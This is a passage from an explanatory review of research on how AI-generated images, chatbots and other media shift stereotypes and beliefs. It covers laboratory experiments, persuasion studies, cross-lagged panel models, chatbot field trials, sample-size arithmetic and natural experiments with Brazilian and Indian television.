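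Suppose someone's idea of engineers is a running average of 1,000 earlier pictures, 800 of them of men. Adding 24 pictures of men raises the share of men from 80% to 80.5%, while adding 24 pictures of women lowers it to 78.1%. The second change is four times as large because the new pictures differ more from what the person had seen before. People do not literally keep such an average, but the example suggests that counter-stereotypic pictures should have a larger effect than stereotyped ones. If stereotyped pictures had a quarter of the average effect of 0.11, they would raise bias by about 0.03, too little for the experiment to detect.

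Participants could have scored much higher on the test, since IAT scores can go up to about 2 and the objects-only group averaged 0.20. If the explanation is right, the limit comes from earlier experience instead. Experimenters would have to look for an effect among people with less of it, such as young children, or test beliefs about an occupation too new to have a stereotype. Even young children may have had too much experience, since Sim and colleagues cite research that found the link between men and brilliance by the age of six.

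The explanation also poses a problem for research on belief drift. Adults who have absorbed a stereotype for decades are the easiest people to recruit, but they are probably the least likely to show an effect of further exposure. AI images may mainly keep their beliefs where they are while the world changes. A short experiment cannot detect this, because the comparison group's beliefs have no time to change either.

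### Frequent users and a ten-week follow-up

Sim and colleagues also asked participants how often they used image generators. In the second experiment, frequent users agreed more with statements linking men to genius (r = 0.19) and scored higher on hostile sexism (r = 0.21) and benevolent sexism, the view that women are delicate and need protection (r = 0.13). The first experiment gave similar results. Sim and colleagues see this as a hint of longer-term effects from repeated exposure, but they stress that it is only a correlation.

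There are good reasons to doubt that exposure is the main cause. A correlation of 0.20 is about twice the average from fifty years of cultivation research, and image generators had been widely available for only two or three years. Seeing stereotyped pictures in the experiment did not change participants' answers on the brilliance scale. Gender is an obvious confounder because men scored much higher on hostile sexism (equivalent to a correlation of about 0.30). If being a man also had a correlation of 0.25 with using generators, controlling for gender would reduce the 0.20 correlation to about 0.14. Other differences, such as politics, could reduce it further. Participants may also have held sexist views before they started using generators.

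About ten weeks after the first experiment, some of the participants took the IAT again, which Sim and colleagues report in a footnote and an appendix. This follow-up could test whether a change lasted, but only the counter-stereotypic pictures had produced a clear change. Detecting whether that change lasted would have required nearly everyone to return. If half of each group returned, a reduction of 0.29 that had not faded at all would still have had less than an even chance of reaching significance. The follow-up also cannot show whether effects build up with repeated exposure, because participants saw no more of the study's pictures before the second test.

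### Learning a bias from an AI's answers

People's judgements move much further when they have no settled view. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed participants sets of twelve faces for half a second per set and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but a first group of 50 people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias.

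The researchers then trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. The model exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When a model cannot predict individual answers well, it can raise its score by choosing the more common answer more often. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the model on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it chose "more sad" every time. The same mechanism might help explain why image generators exaggerate the majority group's share of an occupation, although the researchers did not test a generator in this way.

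Next, 50 new people judged 300 sets of faces. For each set they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Glickman and Sharot measured the first answer, given before people saw the model's. In the first block of 50 sets, people answered "more sad" 50.7% of the time, and in the last block 61.4%. They moved almost three quarters of the way to the model's 65%, without being told whether any answer was correct.

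To test whether it mattered that the partner was an AI, the researchers varied both the source of the answers and what participants believed about the source. The table shows the average rise in "more sad" answers from each group's starting level, in percentage points.

| Source of the answers | Participants thought it was an AI | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | +6.4 | +3.9 |
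| Other people | +2.5 | +0.9 |

The 0.9-point rise among people who knew their partner was human could easily be chance. The label and the source both made a difference. However, the human partners were also less biased than the model, answering "more sad" about 55% of the time compared with the model's 65%. The experiment therefore does not show that people learn more from an AI than from an equally biased person.

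Participants also misjudged how much they had been swayed. In another task, they estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, alongside an accurate algorithm and one that overestimated by about 25 points. They said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had changed their answers by similar amounts. This is a reason not to measure the effects of synthetic media by asking people whether it has affected them.

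These tasks are very different from judgments involving stereotypes. Few people have a strong opinion about the average mood of twelve faces, so participants had little reason to resist the model's answers. The researchers had also told participants that the model was trained for the task, which made learning from it reasonable. Readers who see a picture beside an article are not told that it accurately shows who becomes a programmer.

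### The financial manager experiment

Glickman and Sharot's third experiment was closer to everyday exposure. They asked an older version of Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85 of the 100 pictures showed white men. A hundred participants looked at sets of six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then viewed 100 screens, each showing three of the AI pictures for 1.5 seconds, while the other half saw abstract fractal patterns. Afterward, everyone repeated the choice.

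In the group that saw the AI pictures, the share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In the fractal group it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is about 7 points (d = 0.46), with an interval from about 1 to 13 points. The result is just significant, and with only 50 people per group, an effect had to be at least about d = 0.4 to reach significance, so the true effect may well be smaller. Glickman and Sharot found the same pattern in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task, which makes a fluke less likely. They did not test whether the change lasted beyond the session.

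The pictures had far more room to change participants' answers in this experiment than in Sim and colleagues', because participants chose a white man about a third of the time and the pictures showed one 85% of the time. The final question was also about the job that participants had just seen 300 times, so some of them may have guessed what the researchers expected, or answered about the pictures instead of the real world.

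Comparing AI pictures with fractals also makes AI look more influential than it would be in practice, because outside the laboratory an AI picture often replaces a photograph. Suppose people move a fixed fraction of the distance between their starting point and what they see. Moving 7 points towards pictures 53 points away is about 13% of the distance. If 60% of ordinary stock photos of financial managers showed white men, those photos would move people by about 3.7 points, so switching to AI pictures would add only 3.3 of the 7 points.

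### Human-made pictures and a three-day test

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, measured the effect of ordinary pictures. They ran their experiment in March 2022, before image generators were widely available, so the pictures were almost certainly human-made. The 423 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, were split into three groups and searched Google. In two groups, each person looked up 22 occupations, with one group searching for pictures and the other for news text. The control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. After each search, participants rated an occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

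People who searched for pictures gave ratings that were, on average, 0.06 further from neutral than either other group's. That is about three percentage points if the ratings are read as shares of men and women. Text had no detectable effect, probably because a written description of a doctor often does not mention gender, while a photograph nearly always shows it. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For fashion and other models, the average rating was −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after picture searches.

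Participants also took an IAT on men and science immediately after the searches and again three days later. The picture group scored 0.11 higher than the control group at first, and was the only group still significantly above it after three days. This is some of the best evidence that an effect of pictures can outlast the session, but it is weak. The picture group's initial lead over the text group was not significant, and Guilbeault and colleagues call the IAT results suggestive because the scores were less stable between their two studies than the ratings were. The IAT also did not measure whether the change in ratings lasted.

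Human-made pictures can therefore affect beliefs too. These results seem to conflict with those of Sim and colleagues, who found no increase in bias from stereotyped pictures. The searches took longer, covered more occupations and required people to choose a picture themselves. The IAT also concerned science, a subject closer to the jobs on display. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain the conflicting results.

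In a preregistered experiment, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025, *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*) also found that AI-generated faces that left out some groups increased people's racial and gender biases. Inclusive sets of faces reduced those biases. Labelling the pictures as AI-generated made no difference. If that holds up, the labels that EU law now requires would tell people where a picture came from without weakening its influence on stereotypes.

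### Advice and writing assistance

AI can also shape what people write about others. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students at a university in Bangladesh to write a career plan for an imaginary graduate. They used four life stories, each with a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a chatbot told to ignore gender, and some used one secretly told to suggest stereotypically male jobs for men and female jobs for women.

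With the biased assistant, 71% of the essays (30 of 42) recommended a job that fitted the stereotype for the graduate's gender, compared with 45% (18 of 40) when students wrote alone. The difference is 26 points, but with so few essays the true difference could be from about 6 to 47 points. None of the students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

The neutral assistant produced the lowest rate, 39%, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may reduce stereotyping. That is doubtful, because the students who used it recommended male-dominated jobs for about 60% of the women and 60% of the men. An assistant that steers everyone towards male-dominated jobs matches the stereotype only for men, so it can score 50% or lower while still favouring those jobs.

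Students may not have believed what they wrote in the essays they handed in. When the biased assistant wrote career plans on its own, 74% fitted the stereotype, almost the same as the students' 71%, so many students may just have accepted its suggestions. But even if no student's belief changed, the essays could still affect the people who read them. A counsellor who used such an assistant could pass a stereotype on to hundreds of teenagers without believing it.

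The same caution applies to *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025). Participants looked at strangers' faces and chose the character traits that fitted their first impression, at first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. In the second of two experiments with single-word recommendations, which had larger groups, participants' choices reflected 46% of the bias in recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes, but 29% in those that challenged them. So stereotyped advice had more influence, whereas in Sim and colleagues' first experiment only the counter-stereotypic pictures had an effect. The recommended traits stayed highlighted while participants chose, so the experiment measured how readily people follow advice. People can easily accept advice they already agree with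 even if it does not strengthen their beliefs.

### How long persuasion by conversation lasts

The best evidence of lasting change comes from conversations in which an AI sets out to change someone's mind. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a short conversation with a chatbot cut people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. However, a good counterargument may quickly undo a change that would otherwise last for weeks. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a chatbot argue for theories that participants were unsure about, which raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical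 than they had been at the start.

These figures are a poor guide to the effects of AI pictures because deliberate persuasion differs from incidental exposure. In the conversations, people state a belief, read arguments aimed at it and think about their answer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes of the effect one at a time, for example by shortening the AI's replies or telling participants that it would try to persuade them. The effect became much smaller only when the AI was told to persuade without facts or arguments. A picture of a male programmer offers no argument, and most people who see it are thinking about something else. Its effect might fade faster because people have no arguments to remember. It might also meet less resistance because people don't argue with a picture they have barely noticed.

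### From one session to years of scrolling

The experiments show that AI content can change people's judgements within minutes, most clearly when people have no firm view or when the question closely matches what they have just seen. They also support a mechanism in which people treat repeated examples as information about the world. It is much harder to test whether many brief exposures add up. The rise from 50.7% to 61.4% in Glickman and Sharot happened in one sitting, so the effect had no time to fade between exposures. If it faded overnight, ten sessions on ten different days would leave people about where one session did. A proper test would give some people one session and others ten, spaced days apart, and measure everyone's beliefs a few weeks after the last one.

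People outside the laboratory also encounter counterexamples to stereotypes. Someone who sees ten generated pictures of male developers in a week may also sit next to a female developer at work, and may read one of Gemini's profiles, most of which describe women. An experiment that shows each group only one kind of content measures the effect of that content alone, not how much of the effect remains after people encounter counterexamples. Guilbeault and colleagues' three-day test is more informative than the immediate ones because participants went back to their ordinary lives in between. Researchers could study these competing influences directly by showing some participants both kinds of picture in different orders and proportions.

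Real feeds also show people such pictures much less often. Participants in the financial manager experiment saw 300 pictures of one occupation in two and a half minutes, while someone who came across one a day would need about ten months to see as many. People can also skip what they dislike in a feed, and recommendation systems adjust to what they skip. When Sim and colleagues asked participants how an image generator should portray occupations, only 4% chose pictures that run against the stereotype, so people may rarely ask for the pictures most likely to weaken it. To measure the effect of a real feed, researchers would have to change what people's own apps show them and question the same people repeatedly for months.

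## Panels and long field trials: following the same people

A panel questions the same people several times, so it can show changes that separate polls miss. Suppose people guess, on average, that 80% of developers are men, both this year and next. Two polls of different people would show no change, but a panel might show that a third of people had raised their guess by five points and another third had lowered theirs by five. Researchers could then check whether the people who raised their guesses had seen more synthetic media.

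Panels also measure a change in the average more precisely than separate polls do, because each person's usual answer cancels out. If people's answers in two rounds have a correlation of 0.7, a panel of 300 measures the change as precisely as two separate polls of 1,000 people each. Working out whether exposure changed belief or belief changed exposure is much harder, and the most common statistical method for it can give false answers.

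### The cross-lagged panel model

That method is the cross-lagged panel model, which psychologists have used widely since the 1990s. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles in which it accounted for more than 90% of the models of two-way influence. For exposure and belief, it consists of two equations:

exposure now = a₁ + β₁ × exposure last time + γ₁ × belief last time + error

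belief now = a₂ + β₂ × belief last time + γ₂ × exposure last time + error

The two β values show how much each measure persists from one round to the next. γ₂ is the expected difference between the current guesses of two people who gave the same guess last time but whose exposure differed by one unit. Researchers usually interpret γ₂ as the effect of media on belief, and γ₁ as the effect of belief on what people choose to see.

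*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) showed that these readings can be wrong if people differ in lasting ways. Suppose everyone has a usual level of exposure and a usual guess, and neither changes. Technology workers see more AI images and also guess higher, so the two usual levels have a correlation of 0.5 across the population. In each round, both measures also vary at random around the person's usual level, by as much as the usual levels vary between people. What people see has no effect on what they guess.

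In this population, answers to the same question in two rounds have a correlation of 0.5. Exposure and guesses have a correlation of 0.25, whether they come from the same round or different ones. When both measures are standardised, the formula is

γ₂ = (r₁ − r₀ × r_b) / (1 − r₀²)

Here r₀ is the correlation between exposure and belief in the same round, r₁ between exposure in one round and belief in the next, and r_b between beliefs in the two rounds. The result is (0.25 − 0.25 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.0625), or 0.13. In a panel of 1,000 people, this would be almost five standard errors from zero. By symmetry, γ₁ is also 0.13, so researchers would report that exposure and belief influence each other when neither affects the other.

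The error arises because last year's answer is only a rough guide to a person's usual answer. Two people might both have guessed 80% last year, one a heavy user of image generators and the other a light user. Heavy users usually guess higher, so 80% was probably a low answer for the heavy user, whose next guess will tend to be higher. In the model, that rise looks like an effect of the images.

Lasting differences between children could also explain why viewing and fear each predicted the other among Gerbner's New Jersey schoolchildren. If some children were more fearful and watched more television than others in every year, that pattern could appear without either causing the other.

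### Separating lasting differences from changes

The remedy that Hamaker and colleagues proposed is the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It splits each measurement into three parts:

answer = everyone's average in that round + the person's lasting difference from the average + the person's deviation in that round

The two equations then apply only to the deviations. γ₂ measures whether people who saw more synthetic media than is usual for them later guess higher than is usual for them. In the example above, γ₂ would be zero, because the lasting differences account for the whole link between exposure and guesses.

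Splitting the answers in this way takes at least three rounds. With two, a correlation of 0.5 between people's guesses could mean that they have lasting differences, or that half of any temporary deviation carries over to the next round. A third round helps because carried-over deviations fade, while lasting differences do not. If there were only lasting differences, the correlation between the first and third rounds would still be 0.5, and if there were only carry-over, it would be 0.25. For a mixture, assuming that the spread of answers and the rate of carry-over stay the same,

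carry-over = (c₁₂ − c₁₃) / (1 − c₁₂)

lasting share = (c₁₂ − carry-over) / (1 − carry-over)

Here c₁₂ is the correlation between rounds one and two, and c₁₃ that between rounds one and three. If c₁₂ is 0.5 and c₁₃ is 0.4, the carry-over is 0.2 and lasting differences make up 37.5% of the variation in answers.

The older model can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model* (Cao, 2026) gives a numerical example that applies here. Suppose people who see a lot of AI images usually guess lower than others, perhaps because more of them know the labour statistics, and the correlation between usual exposure and usual guess is −0.5. Suppose also that when a person's exposure rises by one standard deviation, their next guess rises by 0.10 standard deviations. If half of each deviation carries over to the next survey wave, the older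 model estimates this effect as −0.013 instead of 0.10. It also estimates the effect of belief on exposure as −0.067, when the true effect is zero. Researchers would conclude that belief affects exposure, when in fact only exposure affects belief.

### Objections to both models

Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports that some researchers still defend the older model, arguing that many psychological theories concern long-lasting differences between people, which the newer model sets aside. Cultivation is one such theory. If someone saw skewed pictures every day for five years before the panel began and now always guesses 85%, the newer model treats that guess as a lasting trait and excludes it from the media effect. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* takes the opposite view. The older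 model's critics have the better argument, because a model that mixes a lasting effect of images with the effect of working in technology measures neither. However, because the newer model excludes lasting differences, a null result from it provides little evidence about the effect of exposure before the panel started.

The newer model assumes that people's lasting differences are unrelated to their deviations. This assumption can fail when a change is already under way as the panel begins. For example, teenagers who started using an image generator a year earlier may still be moving towards a new usual guess, and those whose guesses will rise most would start furthest below their new level. Usami describes an alternative from economics, the dynamic panel model, which handles lasting differences in another way. Cao proves that the newer model has no unique solution if deviations carry over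 in full from every round to the next. The model therefore has trouble with a belief that changes and never changes back, which is what lasting drift would look like.

Neither model removes confounders that change over time. Someone who takes a job at a software company will probably see more AI pictures and start working mostly with men in the same year. A panel with yearly interviews will also miss an effect that fades within a week.

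Both models also let the overall average change freely from round to round. If synthetic media raised every person's guess by two points, that shift would appear in the averages and not affect γ₂. These models can show whether people whose exposure changes more also change their beliefs more, but they cannot detect belief drift that everyone shares.

### When beliefs shape exposure

The communication researcher Michael Slater proposed that media choice and media effects form a loop, which he called a reinforcing spiral. A person who thinks of developers as men picks pictures of male developers, the pictures strengthen the belief, and the stronger belief makes the person more likely to pick such pictures again. The two equations describe this spiral when γ₁ and γ₂ are both positive.

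Most such loops settle down. Suppose half of any deviation in exposure or belief carries over to the next round, both γ values are 0.1, and a new app adds one unit to a person's exposure in every round. The person's belief eventually settles 0.42 units above where it started, compared with 0.40 if belief had no effect on exposure, so the spiral adds only about 4%. If both γ values were 0.3, the belief would rise by 1.88 units with the spiral and 1.20 without it. It would grow without limit only if γ₁ × γ₂ were greater than (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂), which is 0.25 here.

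Research on political news suggests that avoidance can keep people from revising a belief. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, linked surveys to people's web browsing and found that people held hostile views of news sources associated with the other party, which they rarely visited. The researchers argue that these views rest on inaccurate stereotypes and that seeing the other side's news can make the views less hostile. The stereotypes concern news outlets, not social groups, but someone who never asks an AI for pictures of female engineers might be similarly slow to revise a belief.

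Beliefs are only one reason people choose what they watch. According to *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025), nonpolitical features of a channel can lead people to watch it habitually even if they do not fully share its slant. Someone may likewise use an image generator because it is free, regardless of what its pictures show. The less beliefs determine exposure, the weaker the spiral in which each reinforces the other. To measure the effect of exposure alone, researchers can assign what people see, so that beliefs no longer influence it.

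### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

For *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a field trial with 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, who watched it for an average of 14 hours a week. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they randomly assigned 304 of them to be paid $15 an hour to watch its competitor CNN instead, while the other 459 carried on as usual. They used weekly quizzes to check that the paid group was watching. From 31 August to 25 September 2020, that group averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week, or about 23 hours in all.

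*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that three days after the payments stopped, the paid group was more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of then-President Donald Trump. They were also less likely to believe that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot more police if Joe Biden won the election. Attitudes to race, policing and climate change were largely the same in both groups.

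The belief about activists counts as a stereotype under a broad definition, because it links a group with a behaviour, although it is also a prediction about one election. The trial did not include the questions stereotype researchers ask about the traits or occupations of social groups. Its result on attitudes to race is still informative. Fox was covering race and protests intensively that month while CNN concentrated on the pandemic, but three and a half weeks of seeing much less coverage of race did not noticeably change people's attitudes.

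However, the trial was too small to rule out slow drift. With groups of 304 and 459, it had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference of about 0.2, or about 0.15 if the researchers had a good measure of each person's earlier attitude. It would probably have missed a shift of 0.05 in attitudes to race.

Two months later, most participants had gone back to Fox and the changes in their opinions had faded, so it is unclear whether they forgot what they had learned or watching Fox again changed their minds back. The difference matters for synthetic media because people who keep seeing AI images would not go back to their old media diet. A trial could separate the two explanations by paying some participants to watch neither channel afterwards.

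One advantage of this design over the laboratory experiments with fractals and books is that the comparison group watched what the paid group would otherwise have watched, so the trial measured the effect of replacing one kind of content with another. A trial of AI images could do the same by replacing the generated pictures in half the participants' feeds with stock photographs and logging what everyone saw.

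### Trials with chatbots

Researchers have also run trials of generative AI that last days or weeks. The longest of the three in the table, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had 981 participants. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues recruited 992 people for daily conversations with a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested the companion app Replika.

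 The table shows how the three trials differed.

| Trial | Length | What participants did | Comparison | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day | Other versions of the chatbot and other topics | Loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence, problematic use |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Three weeks, with a follow-up four weeks later | Chatted with Replika | Word games | Social health and relationships |
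| Akbulut and colleagues | Five days | Asked for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day | The same chatbot without personal information | Closeness to the AI, reliance on it, willingness to share and seek advice |

None of the three measured stereotypes, so they are useful here mainly as examples of how to run long trials. Fang and colleagues found that participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialised slightly less. The researchers could not attribute either change to the chatbot because everyone in the trial used one, and holidays or the time of year could have caused the same changes. The Replika trial avoided this problem by having its comparison group play word games.

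Random assignment also didn't control how much people used the chatbot. Average use in the four-week trial ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day, and the heaviest users ended up lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more. A trial of AI images would face the same problem if it compared heavy and light scrollers. To avoid it, researchers would have to compare the groups as originally assigned, or assign the amount of exposure too.

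The timing of the baseline measure also matters. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week, so their baseline included any effect of that week. In a stereotype trial, beliefs might change most in the first few days.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations with one that had a summary of the participant's survey answers and one that had no personal information. Participants felt closer to the AI with each session, but at about the same rate in all three groups. Closeness and the sharing of personal information rose together, and the researchers suggest that later studies use cross-lagged models to test whether one leads to the other. Five daily rounds of data are more than enough to fit the random-intercept version of these models.

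### How many people a trial needs

The earlier estimate of 15.7 / d² people per group comes from two conventions. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The sum is 2.8, its square is about 7.85, and comparing two groups doubles that to 15.7.

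A baseline measure, taken before exposure starts, reduces the number because researchers can subtract out the part of each answer that they could have predicted. If the baseline and final answers have a correlation of r, then

people per group ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r²) / d²

| Effect (d) | No baseline | Baseline with r = 0.5 | Baseline with r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 175 | 130 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 4,700 | 3,200 |
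| 0.02 | 39,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |

A correlation of 0.5 is typical of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), and 0.7 is slightly below the usual figure for agreement scales over a month or two. Over a year or more, correlations will probably be lower and the savings smaller. The savings also shrink if researchers subtract each person's first answer from the last, because the factor becomes 2 × (1 − r). This saves nothing at r = 0.5 and makes the estimate less precise below that.

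Surveying people more than once after the exposure also reduces the sample needed. If answers from any two rounds correlate at 0.7, averaging three follow-up surveys cuts the number of people needed to detect an effect of d = 0.05 from 3,200 per group to about 1,950. This assumes the effect is the same in all three surveys. If it is still growing, the average will be smaller than the final effect.

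The chatbot trials were much smaller because they were looking for larger effects. Akbulut and colleagues set their smallest effect of interest, the size below which a finding would not matter in practice, at d = 0.30. They aimed for 380 people per group, more than the table gives, because they wanted a 90% chance of detecting that effect and had to allow for testing many outcomes. That threshold is reasonable for a study of how people relate to a chatbot, but the fastest recorded change in stereotypes, from all causes together, is about d = 0.02 a year.

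Such a trial would be expensive. At the CNN trial's rates, 23 hours of viewing costs about $350 per person, so paying one group of 20,000 would cost about $7 million, not counting surveys. Participants who ignore their instructions raise the cost further. If half of the exposed group never looked at the assigned content, the average effect would be halved and the trial would need four times as many people. Changing the pictures in people's existing feeds would avoid paying them to watch, but it would require either a platform's cooperation or software that participants agree to install.

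### Dropout and repeated questions

Large samples reduce random error but not the bias caused by people dropping out. Suppose 10% of the people who see stereotyped pictures quit because the pictures annoy them, and their guesses were half a standard deviation below their group's average. The average among those who remain rises by 0.056 standard deviations, although nobody has changed their mind. This rise is larger than the effect the trial was designed to detect.

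In the trial of personalised chatbots, 1,107 people completed the first session and 999 completed all five, a loss of almost 10% in five days. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because different kinds of people can leave two groups at the same rate. Researchers can check for this by comparing the baseline answers of those who left each group. They can also keep surveying people who have stopped looking at the assigned content. Losses add up over longer periods, and a panel that loses 5% of its members every month has only 54% of them after a year.

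Answering the questions may change the people who stay in the panel. Someone asked every month to estimate what share of developers are men may look up the answer, repeat their last guess, or start noticing who appears in pictures of offices. This effect, which survey researchers call panel conditioning, could make their guesses more accurate or more stable than those of the rest of the population. The IAT has a similar problem because people get used to the sorting task, so it was useful that Charlesworth and colleagues checked their trends among first-time test-takers.

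Conditioning may also have contributed to the rising closeness scores in the trial of personalised chatbots. Every participant had a conversation and then answered the same questions each day, so the rise could have come from the conversations, the questions or both. A fourth group that answered the questions without using a chatbot would have helped to separate the two effects.

If questioning affects two groups equally, its effect cancels out when researchers compare them, but not if the questions change how people respond to the content, for example by making them notice that every engineer in their feed is a man. Researchers can test for this by giving the baseline survey to half of the exposed people and half of the unexposed people, then comparing the effect of exposure among those who answered the survey with the effect among those who did not. Detecting a difference between the two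 effects takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size, so the test is practical only for fairly large distortions.

A cheaper check is to question a fresh sample at the end of the study. If panel members guess that 80% of developers are men and newly recruited people with similar backgrounds guess 83%, being in the panel may have changed the answers, or the people who stayed may differ from those who left. Comparing the baseline answers of people who stayed and people who left can help tell which.

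## Natural experiments: when media reach some people first

Nobody can run a randomised trial of media exposure for twenty years, but broadcasters, regulators and newspaper readers have sometimes created something close to one by accident. A television network may put up transmitters in one region long before another, or a whole county may stop buying a newspaper. If the reason has nothing to do with what people there already believed, researchers can compare the places the change reached with the places it missed. These events come closer to testing belief drift than any experiment, because the exposure lasts for years and happens in ordinary life. However, every result depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the change.

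### The estimate and its main assumption

Suppose a search engine starts showing AI-generated pictures in Region A but, for legal reasons, leaves them out in Region B for several years. Researchers ask people in both regions what share of software developers are men.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (AI pictures) | 80% | 83% | +3 points |
| Region B (no AI pictures) | 76% | 77% | +1 point |
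| Difference | 4 points | 6 points | **+2 points** |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 2 points. The change in Region A alone is 3 points, but that includes the effect of whatever also raised guesses in Region B. The gap between the regions at the end is 6 points, but 4 of those points were there before the pictures arrived.

The method estimates B₀, the guess people in Region A would have made without the pictures, at 81%. That is right only if guesses in Region A would otherwise have risen by the same one point as in Region B. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't test it directly, but they can check whether guesses in the two regions moved together in earlier years. They can also run placebo tests, for example by pretending that the pictures arrived three years earlier. If the method finds an "effect" then too, something other than the pictures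 is making guesses in the two regions diverge.

Whether trends are parallel can depend on the unit of measurement. If 40% of people in one region and 20% in another hold a stereotype, and both shares fall by a tenth, the first falls by 4 percentage points and the second by 2. An analyst who compares changes in percentage points would find a 2-point effect, while one who compares proportional changes would find none.

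Another problem arises when a change reaches many regions at different times, as most media do. The usual regression gives every region and every year its own average level, then estimates a single number for the effect of the pictures. That number combines many two-by-two comparisons, and in some of them the comparison group is a region that already has the pictures. Suppose the pictures raise guesses by 2 points each year after they arrive. When they reach the late region, the guess there rises from 80% to 82%, while the guess in the early region rises from 84% to 86%. Subtracting one change from the other gives zero, although the pictures raised guesses in both regions. Econometricians described this problem in detail only around 2020. The bias is worst when effects build up over time, as drift would, and it usually makes them look too small. Researchers can avoid this bias by comparing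 each region only with regions that the change has not yet reached.

### Soap operas in Brazil and cable television in India

The longest exposure in this literature is to Rede Globo, Brazil's dominant television network. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) asked whether its evening soap operas led women to have fewer children. In the 2008 working paper, they coded 115 of the soap operas and found that 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and another 21% had one. At 1970 birth rates, a Brazilian woman would have had almost six. Globo's signal reached 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991, so some areas had about twenty years more exposure than others.

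A simple comparison of areas with and without Globo greatly overstated its effect on family size. After allowing for the national decline in births, women in areas with Globo had on average 0.29 fewer children than women elsewhere. But Globo had reached the most developed areas first, where families were already smaller. When La Ferrara and colleagues compared each area with itself over time, the difference shrank to 0.024.

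Yearly births respond faster than the total number of children women have had. In areas with Globo, a woman's chance of giving birth in any year was 0.6 percentage points lower, about 6% of the average chance. If that held at every age from 15 to 49, it would add up to about 0.2 fewer children per woman. Brazil's fertility rate fell by 2.9 children between 1970 and 1991, so Globo would explain only about 7% of the fall.

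The evidence that Globo caused this difference is fairly good. Governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, and after the economists controlled for lasting differences between areas, Globo's arrival was unrelated to earlier birth rates. Placebo tests using its future arrival showed no effect. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name children after characters in that year's soap operas. The arrival of a rival network, SBT, which broadcast imported programmes from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on births, which suggests that content mattered as well as television itself.

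This evidence is limited for research on stereotypes because the census recorded births, not beliefs. Births could fall because a soap opera changed people's idea of a normal family, or because the advertisements made them prefer buying a car to having a fourth child.

Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, measured attitudes directly by surveying the same people in 180 villages in rural India from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages during the study. After it arrived, women were less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons to daughters. Jensen and Oster estimated that 45 to 70% of the gap between rural and urban attitudes closed within two years.

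That is a very fast change. Iversen and Palmer-Jones noted in a replication project, also titled *The Power of TV*, that the finding ran against the usual view that such norms have deep roots and change mainly when women gain education, land or paid work. One reason for caution is that the comparison depends on 21 villages, and anything else that reached them along with cable, such as a better road, could have contributed. Another is that the study recorded what women told interviewers, and urban characters on cable may have taught viewers which answers educated visitors approve of before changing what viewers thought.

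### Less crime news in Italy

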